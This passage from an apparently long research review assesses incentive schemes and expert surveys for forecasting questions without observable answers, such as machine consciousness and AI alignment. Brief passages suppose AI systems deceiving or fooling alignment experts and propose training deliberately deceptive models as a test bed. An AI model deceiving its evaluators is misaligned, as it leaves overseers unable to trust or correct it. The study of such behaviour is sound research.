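| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Errors are scaled so that the lottery group's average is zero, and lower is better. On best guesses, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring, and both clearly beat the lottery. On all five figures, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time).

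The experiment was too small to show that the two methods are equally good. Averages, unlike medians, reflect how bad the worst forecasts are. On average, Brier scoring improved best guesses by 0.18 over the lottery and reciprocal scoring by 0.12. With groups of this size, the difference of 0.06 has a margin of error of about 0.13. Reciprocal scoring could therefore be slightly better than Brier scoring, or it could provide none of Brier scoring's improvement over the lottery.

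Lehmann's more basic objection is that the participants predicted a separate panel of experts, who were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, rather than one another. In the full version of reciprocal scoring, two teams have only each other to predict, and both might settle for a lazy answer. This experiment shows that people will work about as hard to predict good forecasters as to predict the world, but it does not test whether two teams predicting each other would avoid lazy answers.

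The prizes also weakened the incentive to forecast honestly in both scored groups. A forecaster who must finish in the top five of more than 400 to win a prize may do better with a bold guess than with her honest one. Lehmann finds this flaw in most experiments on peer scoring, though probably few participants understand the rules well enough to exploit it.

### Forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies

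Karger and colleagues had already tried the two-team version in the summer of 2020. They recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records and asked them how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. The forecasters then estimated how each of 13 policies, including two bundles of measures, would change the 2020 death toll if the government imposed it immediately.

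The teams ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings). Together, they expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

This agreement shows that the forecasts were not random, but it is weak evidence that they were right. The forecasters all had access to the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. Some of the agreement follows from logic alone, since a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people also bans gatherings of more than 50, and the best-rated bundle included three of the other policies on the list. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, so it would be perfect even if one team thought every policy would save twice as many lives as the other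 team did.

The forecasts of total deaths did have answers. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the country had passed 316,000 by late September. The forecasters had allowed for some of this error, since they had given a 25% chance that 2020 deaths would exceed a level close to the actual total. But the bonus depended only on the other team's median, so forecasters who were too optimistic lost no bonus if the other team was equally optimistic.

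Later research provides a rough check on the policy forecasts. A study of 114 areas of Europe found, as the teams had predicted, that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. The teams ranked a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because the order they described was stricter than most American orders.

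In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though the average difference was only about 15%.

### A game in which players stopped telling the truth

Peer prediction did much worse in a 2014 experiment. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues had 1,988 online workers play a game about Halloween. A group of children visit a house, which is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets in a type A house and 70% in a type B house, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and then tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each child according to her own claim and the claim of another child chosen at random.

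| Other child's claim | Payment for claiming M&M's | Payment for claiming gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.30 |
| Gummy bears | $0.10 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a child with a gummy bear can expect to earn about 90 cents for reporting it and 57 cents for claiming M&M's. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays each child 91 cents on average. But if all the children claim M&M's whatever they received, each earns $1.50.

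The players found this out quickly. They played 20 rounds in groups of three without talking, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. The share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of groups ended up honest. When Gao and colleagues paid the same amount for agreeing on either sweet, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, the more common sweet.

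The researchers then changed the payments to discourage collusion. In one version, each player in a group of four earned 15 cents if everyone made the same claim, compared with an expected 50 cents if everyone was honest. Almost no groups colluded, but none became consistently honest. By the end, about a quarter of the players were claiming M&M's regardless of what they had received.

Another 411 people played alone for a fixed payment of 90 cents, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than lying.

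*Trick or Treat* was a hard test for peer prediction. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that the honest answer took almost no effort and that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium. A real organiser would presumably encourage honesty. Players could also learn to collude over many rounds, whereas a survey usually asks each question once. The players on flat pay never saw anyone else's claims, so comparing them with the other players is not clean either. Even so, the experiment refutes the idea that people will choose the honest equilibrium just because it is the natural one.

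### Paying people to find out more

Peer scoring might still be useful when finding the honest answer takes effort. Lehmann describes an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2025) in which participants guessed which of two boxes an experimenter had picked. They could guess immediately or first do a tedious task to see a marble drawn from the picked box, repeating the task as often as they liked. One group received flat pay, another bet on the real answer, and a third bet on how the other participants would answer. The researchers explained the payments in full but did not hint that honesty was the best strategy.

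People who bet on the real answer did the most tasks, those who bet on their peers did fewer, and those with flat pay did the fewest. Doing more tasks led to more accurate answers. This is probably the best evidence that scoring people against one another can make them do research. But in a separate study, a very similar scheme had no effect on honesty compared with flat pay.

Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested whether daily peer scores would keep forecasters working. For a week in October 2018, 891 online workers forecast 18 events, such as whether the price of Bitcoin would exceed $6,500 that Saturday. The researchers paid one group by Brier score at the end of the week, a second by a daily peer score, and a third by both. They paid the fourth group only by Brier score, but told each worker every day which quarter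 of the group their peer score put them in.

Workers who received daily peer payments came back more often and updated their forecasts more. But the two groups paid only by Brier score, one with the daily ranking and one without, made the most accurate forecasts. The researchers infer that Brier payments with a daily ranking would work best for long-range questions, since the ranking also increases engagement.

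Their results give little support for this. Workers who received rankings returned less often than those who did not. The researchers found more updating only when they compared the 75 most active workers in each group. The group with rankings was larger (238 people against 207), so its top 75 were slightly more select. Lehmann adds that average errors in every group were worse than random guessing would produce, and that a week is a poor model of the long term.

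Lehmann also objects that the researchers compared workers with forecasters from an earlier tournament, who had been honest because their own pay depended on real outcomes. This objection largely fails if, as Mandal and colleagues describe, they paired each worker with 100 others in the experiment and used the tournament data only to decide which pairs of forecasts count as agreeing.

### Scoring against the crowd

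Experiments on simpler schemes have had mixed results. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts of improbable events and found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts made them significantly more accurate than not scoring them, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. This is encouraging for questions about catastrophes, where a forecaster may never see the event happen.

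Court and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict the opening-weekend takings of Australian films and paid them for being close to the group's median. The participants beat random guessing, but they did much better on other films when their pay depended on the actual takings. Lehmann points out that the second set of films may have been easier to predict, and that participants may not have understood how the researchers would pay them.

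In an experiment on self-resolving markets, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) had people trade on the share of black balls in an urn. Each trader privately saw some balls drawn, and everyone saw the price. A market settled by its own closing price was as accurate as one settled by the contents of the urn. But surprisingly few participants passed a test of the rules, and many may therefore have traded as if the urn would settle both markets. In a smaller study with 78 people, Slamka and colleagues (2012) found self-resolving markets slightly less accurate than an ordinary one. But traders in all the self-resolving markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, which suggests they had little information to share.

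Forsell and colleagues (2019) ran a market on the results of repeated psychology experiments and planned to pay traders according to those results. The experiments took so long that the researchers paid by the closing prices instead, and none of the psychologists who had traded complained. The prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. Lehmann doesn't count this in favour of self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real results to settle their bets.

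### Telling people that honesty pays

Researchers have tested the Bayesian truth serum more often than any other peer-scoring scheme. The scoring is too complicated to explain to participants, so researchers usually just assure them that honest answers will earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". Most of these experiments therefore test the assurance rather than the scoring, and an organiser could give the same assurance without using the serum.

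The assurance works well in some studies. Lehmann describes two about giving to charity or to a public cause. Some participants made real donations, while others only said what they would do.

| Study | Measure | Real donation | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec (2013) | Share of earnings given | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee (2010) | Share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

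Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to flip a coin and report the result, and paid them extra if they reported heads. Participants exaggerated less when told that researchers at MIT had developed a way to detect truth-telling. Showing them their truth-serum scores as they went along made little further difference.

One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments tested the scoring itself. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. The researchers showed them their scores after each answer but did not tell them that honesty would raise those scores. People claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, so they may have learned that exaggerating lowered their scores.

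These studies are about facts that people already know, such as whether they recognise a name. Forecasters have to find something out, and the record on such tasks is poor. In a study of long-term energy prices by Zhou and colleagues (2019), experts who predicted that the price of oil in Australia would rise by 11–25% would have earned a high score, as would those who predicted more than 50%. Those who predicted 26–50% would have lost points, so an expert who honestly expected a rise of 40% would have scored better by giving almost any answer outside that range.

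Philosophical questions are closer to the question of machine consciousness. Schoenegger (2023) gave people philosophical questions and told some of them that honest answers would earn more. This group's answers to four of the seven questions differed significantly from those of people on flat pay. A follow-up with different questions found no effect. Where the answers did differ, nobody could tell which group's were more accurate.

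The assurance that honest answers earn the most may also be false. It is true only if everyone else answers honestly and the theory's other assumptions hold, which no organiser can promise. Lehmann worries that participants who discover this will stop trusting researchers.

### Using cheap judgement to predict expensive judgement

Some organisers trust a judge but can't have that judge evaluate every question. One experiment tried the random audits described earlier. Forecasters predicted what a generalist researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about a set of historical claims, and she then investigated a random sample of them. The organisers also recorded her initial estimates, so they could measure how much closer the forecasts were to her conclusions than those estimates were.

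An experiment like this can show whether forecasters save an evaluator time, but not whether she is right, so its value for a harder question depends on how much people trust her to answer it. When someone can check the claims, there is also a good theoretical case for checking a few directly. Gao et al., in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyzed a scheme that checks each person's report with a small probability and otherwise pays the same amount whatever the report says. The scheme gives stronger guarantees of honesty than a large class of peer-prediction schemes and needs fewer checks.

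Surrogate scoring works without any checks. It treats other people's judgements as a stand-in for the answer and corrects the score for their errors. Suppose that the stand-in has a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, and that a forecaster's Brier penalty would be B₁ if the target were true and B₀ if it were false. The organiser charges her

((1 − f)B₁ − (1 − h)B₀) / (h − f) if the stand-in says yes, and

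(hB₀ − fB₁) / (h − f) if it says no.

For example, a forecaster who reports 60% has B₁ = 0.16 and B₀ = 0.36. If h = 0.7 and f = 0.2, her penalty is 0.04 after a yes and 0.44 after a no. Her average penalty is then 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.16 if the target is true, and 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.36 if it is false. These averages equal the penalties she would have received if the organiser had known the truth.

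The organiser has to estimate h and f from how often people agree across many questions, assuming that their errors are independent. If everyone shares a mistaken theory, the organiser will interpret their agreement as accuracy and estimate h close to 1 and f close to 0, so the correction will have almost no effect.

Peer scores can also help identify good forecasters before any answers are known. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, applied several such scores to 14 sets of past human forecasts. Giving more weight to the forecasters who scored better produced more accurate combined forecasts than a range of existing methods. In Lehmann's account of a later version of the study, the researchers kept only the top tenth of forecasters, and all five scoring methods, including surrogate scoring, produced similar, mostly small improvements.

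Lehmann considers this kind of evidence nearly useless for judging incentives. Forecasters in such data sets were often competing to predict real outcomes accurately. Peer scores calculated afterwards can show who predicted well, but not how the same people would have behaved if they had known that only agreement would be rewarded.

### How accurately AI systems settle questions

An AI system could replace the human judge, and Bosse and colleagues have measured how often one makes mistakes. In January 2026 they had three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro search the web and settle each of their 1,499 machine-written questions. The three disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cast another vote.

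The expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors. Two were wrong answers. In the other two, the agents answered yes or no when they should have annulled the question for lack of data. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

These two errors are the more worrying for questions that nobody can verify. The system missed two of the three questions that needed annulling. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499. For example, one question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on a web page between two dates. Gemini found that the page had last changed between those dates and answered without checking what had changed. Claude either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or looked up archived copies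 of the page.

Companies have since released more capable models, which may well make fewer of these mistakes. But the 4.9% error rate also depends on the choice of questions. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 questions and used AI agents to remove any that were ambiguous or that another agent might be unable to settle. A question about whether a machine is conscious would have been removed. The error rate therefore measures how well AI systems can look up recorded facts, and is only weak evidence of how well they would judge a question on which experts disagree about what to measure.

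### Moving to questions without answers

All the accuracy figures above come from questions that have answers, since accuracy can't be measured otherwise. Peer scoring can only draw out information that people already have or can get. In the experiments with urns and boxes, the researchers made sure that participants could get some. On short-range questions about oil prices or deaths, forecasters can learn from past data, and superforecasters have earned their reputation by being right about similar things. These advantages don't automatically carry over to questions about machine consciousness, where nobody has a track record.

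The experiments also leave out the most dangerous kind of error, in which everyone shares a false theory. An experimenter could study it by telling traders that black balls are twice as common in one urn as in another, when they are equally common in both. She could measure how often the traders convince one another of a wrong answer, and whether any payment scheme protects traders who doubt what they were told.

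For deceptive intent, researchers can set the answer themselves. They could train some AI systems to deceive and others to be merely error-prone, then ask two teams of forecasters to say which are which, paying each team only for predicting the other's answers. The researchers could then check the forecasts against how they had trained the systems. Good results would still leave some doubt, because a system that learned to deceive by itself might behave differently from one trained to. But this would be a much closer test than forecasting the price of oil. Nobody can run the same experiment for consciousness, because nobody knows how to build one machine that is certainly conscious and another that certainly is not.

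## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Question writers use expert surveys in two ways. They can ask forecasters to predict what share of experts will agree with a statement, then settle the question with a survey. Forecasters can then be right or wrong, but only about the state of expert opinion. Question writers can also ask experts for their own probabilities that the statement is true and publish the median without scoring anyone. These probabilities are about the statement itself, but we may never learn which experts were right.

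### The consciousness question that settled

Only one forecasting question about machine consciousness appears to have been settled by a survey. In *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, Pablo (2019) asked Metaculus users to predict how philosophers would answer an item about future AI systems in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a large poll of academic philosophers. The community prediction from 59 forecasters was 52.7%. The question closed on 1 August 2020, more than two months before the survey began, so nobody could have seen the answers. It settled at 39.19% in October 2021.

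That number is the percentage of respondents who accepted, or leaned towards, the view that some future AI systems are conscious. The organisers had invited 7,685 philosophers from a group of mainly English-speaking countries, and from elsewhere if they published in English. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the item as "Other minds (for which groups are some members conscious?)", with future AI systems as one of the groups. The item set no deadline and did not say what counts as an AI system, so a philosopher who expected a single conscious brain simulation in the year 3000 could have agreed.

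The share of experts who agree with a proposition also can't be read as its probability. Suppose each philosopher agreed if she thought conscious AI more likely than not. The same 39% agreement could then come from groups with very different average probabilities. If those who agreed all put the probability just above 50% and the rest were certain it would never happen, the average would be about 20%. If those who agreed were all certain it would happen and the rest put the probability just under 50%, the average would be about 70%.

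Survey respondents who don't select an answer aren't necessarily rejecting it. According to the blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), only 95% of respondents said that adult humans are conscious, but some of the other 5% may have objected to the question or skipped that option.

The forecasters overestimated the share of philosophers who would agree by 13.5 points. They may have assumed that philosophers thought as they did, but one miss is not enough to tell. We also can't learn from the miss whether future machines will be conscious, because the philosophers would have given much the same answers in 2020 either way. The survey's hit rate and false-alarm rate were therefore almost equal, so its result was a very uninformative stand-in for the answer.

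Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, put nearly the same item to 247 attendees of two 2025 conferences on consciousness. As in 2020, 39% said that some future AI systems are conscious, while 6% said so of current systems, up from 3%. Opinion about future systems may have changed during those five years of rapid progress in AI without affecting the 39% figure, because the samples differed. The 2020 respondents were philosophers, while the largest group at the bigger of the two conferences was neuroscientists. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers also gave no "agnostic" option on this item, though they did on most others. An undecided person could only tick the box or leave it blank, and a blank could not be distinguished from a no.

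### A survey of alignment experts in 2029

A similar question about AI alignment is still open. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) asks what share will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. It opened in January 2025 and should resolve in January 2030. An early forecast from 25 people was 29.8%. The forecast was 40.6% by September 2025 and 19.8%, with 37 forecasters, by June 2026.

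The latest forecast is that about one expert in five will call the techniques sufficient, which is easy to misread as a 20% chance that alignment will succeed. A forecaster who is certain that alignment will fail could honestly enter 60% if she thinks AI systems will fool most of the experts. The survey result also depends on who is still in the field to answer. Researchers who decide the problem is solved may move on to other work, leaving the doubters to respond. Because there are so few forecasters, a handful of newcomers could have caused much of the fall in the forecast.

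The word "sufficient" may cause more trouble than the choice of experts. A commenter on *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, which concerns polls of alignment researchers, complains that their own answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on how the terms are defined. They recommend clarifying each statement until it could be published on Metaculus, which would help with a claim about benchmarks. Techniques that are sufficient for a customer-service chatbot may be insufficient for a system that runs a laboratory, so the 2029 survey needs to specify the systems and the level of risk.

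### Asking experts for their probabilities

Two recent surveys asked people how likely conscious AI is. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI experts, philosophers and professional forecasters. It defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 American adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a first-person perspective on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pain.

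| Sample | Median for the year of the survey | Median for the early 2030s | Median for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 experts (Caviola and Saad) | 4.5% | 20% by 2030 | 65% |
| 582 AI researchers (Dreksler and colleagues) | 1% | 25% by 2034 | 70% |
| 825 US adults (Dreksler and colleagues) | 5% | 30% by 2034 | 60% |

The medians are close, but individual answers vary widely. The AI researchers' probabilities for 2034 had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points around a mean of 34%, which means many people must have answered near zero and many others well above 50%. Their median for 2024 was 1% but their mean was 12%, because a minority thought conscious AI might well exist already.

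The two surveys also asked about different events. Caviola and Saad counted only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly their lives can go. A machine with the inner life of a fish would count for Dreksler and colleagues but not for Caviola and Saad. Many of Caviola and Saad's respondents also allowed for the chance that a catastrophe would prevent anyone from building digital minds. Someone who sees a 30% chance of such a catastrophe, and a 90% chance of digital minds by 2100 if it doesn't happen, should answer 63%. Someone who expects no catastrophe but is much more doubtful about digital minds could give the same answer.

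Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, objects that nobody can forecast the date of an event without specifying the event. The first AI to claim an inner life, the first to match a theory's checklist and the first to learn continually may arrive decades apart. It is also unclear whether the conscious thing would be the trained model, one running copy of it, or the character it plays in a conversation. Caviola and Saad considered setting a rule for telling one digital mind from another but could not find a suitable one. They judged that most answers would not depend on it.

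### How the wording and the sample move the answer

Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI was to have subjective experience by a given date, and asked others when that probability would reach a given level. Americans asked for a probability gave a median of 60% for 2100, while those asked for a date said the probability would reach 90% by 2075. The second group could not answer "never", although in a separate question the public's median probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 25%. Someone who holds that view cannot accurately give a date for 90%, because their probability never rises above 75%. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in the median date between the two wordings, so the distortion is probably worst at high probabilities.

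People become much more sceptical when they judge a particular machine. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined meeting AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, they attributed very little consciousness to these systems. This needn't contradict the 60% for 2100, because a person can think that some machine will probably be conscious by then and still doubt that any particular machine she meets is conscious. The experiments also measured how conscious participants thought a system was, rather than how likely they thought it was to be conscious at all.

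The choice of experts matters at least as much. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the overall median probability of digital minds by 2040 was 40%, but that figure combines groups that disagree.

| Group | People | Median for 2040 | Average guess at the group's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 20 | 35% | 33% |
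| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30% |

The overall median would probably have been lower if Caviola and Saad had recruited 18 forecasters and seven AI experts. They warn that their sample likely overrepresents people who think digital minds are plausible or important.

For the last column, each participant predicted the median answer of their own group, and these predictions helped determine their pay. The AI experts' and forecasters' own beliefs differed by 35 points, but their predictions differed by less than two. If the survey had used peer scoring, paying participants for giving answers that matched their colleagues', both groups might have reported about 31%, hiding their disagreement.

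An audience's interest in a topic can have an even larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median of 5% and a mean of 16% on a similar question. Differences in wording and answer format, along with two years of progress in AI, may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample.

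Readers can also confuse the two uses of a survey. The 582 AI researchers gave a median probability of 25% for AI consciousness by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The philosophy book *AI and Consciousness* reports these figures as the shares of researchers who expected it by those dates. A median of 25% means that at least half of the researchers gave 25% or less, so the share who thought conscious AI more likely than not by 2034 could be anything from zero to half.

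Another approach is to ask experts only about things they can observe. For *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), researchers asked experts which indicators of consciousness several systems possess, then calculated a probability of consciousness under each of several theoretical stances. Six experts answered every question about the language models of 2024, and ten more answered some of them. Like separate forecasts under each theory, this method keeps disagreement about a model apart from disagreement about theories. But the calculation also needs a starting probability, which the experts' answers about indicators can't determine. The researchers centred theirs on one in six. If the indicators tripled the odds of consciousness, the result would be 37.5% from that starting point and 75% from a starting point of one in two.

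### A tournament on human extinction

When experts disagree this much, an obvious response is to trust people who have forecast other things well. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this approach in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

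Nobody can be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so most of the prize money rewarded other things. *The Extinction Tournament* describes three kinds of reward: for arguments that persuaded other participants, for correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, and for predicting other people's forecasts, as in reciprocal scoring. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed attaching a question about other people's forecasts to every long-range question, so that forecasters would get some feedback within days instead of decades. They call this method shadowing. They also advised treating such scores warily unless the scores reduced noise or bias, or helped to predict verifiable events.

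The organisers relied mostly on participants' honesty for the extinction forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. It is therefore unlikely that they disagreed merely because one side had missed evidence that was easy to share.

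By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, though the experts did better on AI questions. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

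| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four of these tests depended on how fast AI models improved, so they are closer to a single test that favours the experts by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, calculated by dividing each expert probability by the superforecasters' and multiplying the results. Someone could also predict the speed of AI progress perfectly and still be wrong about the danger. On climate technology, experts were further off than superforecasters. They expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air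 by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. Neither rule is much help with machine consciousness, since there is no past series to extend.

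The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their forecasts of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. Good short-range forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than bad ones, so trusting the better forecasters doesn't favour either side. This could change when more questions settle in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. This is a panel resolution with Bostrom as the only judge, so forecasters have to predict his judgment as well as the technology.

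### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Better evidence on long-range forecasting skill has to come from forecasts made long ago. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 of what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, forecasters estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997, they also estimated which countries would have their borders change or lose territory to a secession. The researchers chose these events because they are rare and slow but have known causes, which gave forecasters a fair chance of predicting them.

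| Topic | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average | Added error per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat other forecasters. They also beat a rule based on how often countries actually became nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, and accuracy fell faster for borders than for proliferation as the forecast period lengthened. This suggests that knowledge that helps over five years can still help over 25, but only in some fields.

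These results are weak evidence for a general rule because they cover only two topics. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them proliferation specialists, and 34 took part in 1997. The specialists' advantage also depended on how history turned out. It grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had taken place.

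The answer scale makes the study even less useful for judging forecasts of extinction. It went up in steps of 10 percentage points, and forecasters were told to answer zero if their probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The forecasts of 3% and 0.38% from the two sides of the extinction tournament would both have been recorded as zero.

### Finding near-term questions that matter

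If we can't use past accuracy to decide whom to trust about the distant future, the two sides could look for nearer events that would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute searched for such events using "conditional trees", diagrams in which each branch is an observable event, with the probability of the distant outcome if the event happens and if it does not. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions from their answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how informative the answer to each question would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On the measure described earlier, the average question drawn from the interviews and due to resolve by 2030 was about nine times as informative as the popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

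Interviewing experts therefore seems to be a better way to find questions than choosing those that attract the most forecasters. But the popular questions set a low standard, since even the best of them offered well under 1% of the possible information. The ratings were also the superforecasters' predictions of how they would change their minds. People may react differently when the event happens, or react as predicted but be wrong about what it implies.

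Another project at the institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for such questions together. The worried participants, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

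## How forecasting platforms word and settle these questions

Forecasting platforms already carry questions on machine consciousness, alignment and deceptive intent. Most of the people who write these questions deal with the lack of an observable outcome by naming a person, a company or a group of experts whose statement will settle the question. The forecasts therefore depend on what those people will be willing to say as well as on the machines. Several of the forecasts come from about a dozen forecasters or fewer.

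### Consciousness: a philosopher, ten experts or the machine

Two Metaculus questions each depend on what one philosopher believes: *Will David Chalmers believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* (will_aldred, 2023) and *Will Rob Long believe there is conscious AI before 2030?* (will_aldred, 2023). Chalmers is known for work on why physical processes give rise to experience, and Long specialises in the possible consciousness and welfare of AI systems. *Will one of the first AGI claim to be conscious?* (isinlor, 2020) depends on the machine's own output. Manifold's *Will a conscious computer be built before 2050?* requires a reputable institution or a peer-reviewed journal to publish a declaration "stating that computers should be considered conscious". At least ten signatories must have a relevant PhD, a research post and peer-reviewed publications.

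| What settles the question "yes" | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers believes there is conscious AI before 2030 | 57% | 18 | November 2025 |
| Long believes there is conscious AI before 2030 | 57% | 31 | June 2026 |
| One of the first AGIs claims to be conscious | 64% | 236 | November 2025 |
| Ten qualified experts sign a declaration before 2050 | 60% | 12 | September 2025 |

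The four forecasts are close together, but they are for quite different events. The 57% for Chalmers is the chance that the evidence or colleagues' arguments will persuade him by 2030.

It also matters how confident Chalmers must be to count as believing. A philosopher who puts the probability at 55% might not call that a belief. Manifold's *When will I believe an AI is conscious with >66% credence?* removes this ambiguity by setting a threshold. The question's writer, who is also its judge, reports a starting credence of 33% that ChatGPT is conscious. The writer also describes an experiment that would count as evidence, in which researchers would ask a language model how similar its experiences of different words are, then test whether they could predict its answers from its internal activity. Traders know more about this judge than about most panels, but they are still forecasting one person's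 change of mind.

Few people keep these forecasts up to date. In December 2024, will_aldred's Chalmers question stood at 57% with 18 forecasters, and the forecast for Long was 25%. Eleven months later, the Long forecast had risen to 61%, while the Chalmers question was still at 57% with the same 18 forecasters. Probably hardly anyone had returned to the Chalmers question, though forecasters may have thought the year's news would sway Long and not Chalmers.

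The question about an AGI's claims has many more forecasters, but its stand-in event is the least informative of the four. A developer can train a system to say it has feelings or to deny having any, whether or not the system is conscious. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are therefore nearly equal, and the 64% is mostly a forecast of how companies will train their products.

The requirement of ten signatures is less strict than it looks. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers' conference survey, about 15 people said that some current AI systems are conscious. If most of them have the required qualifications, there may already be enough believers to sign. The declaration then depends mainly on whether somebody organises it and an institution agrees to publish it. The market's creator confirmed that only signatures in favour count, so sceptics can't prevent a "yes".

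Manifold's traders found another problem in the original rules, which required "each signatory" to be qualified. One trader asked whether a single politician's signature would invalidate a declaration by 100 experts. The creator's first reply did not settle this, so the trader asked ChatGPT to analyse the wording and posted the result. The creator then amended the rules. The price was 47% with six traders in February 2025, 72% with nine in April and 60% with twelve in September. With so few traders, one newcomer with a strong opinion can move the price this much.

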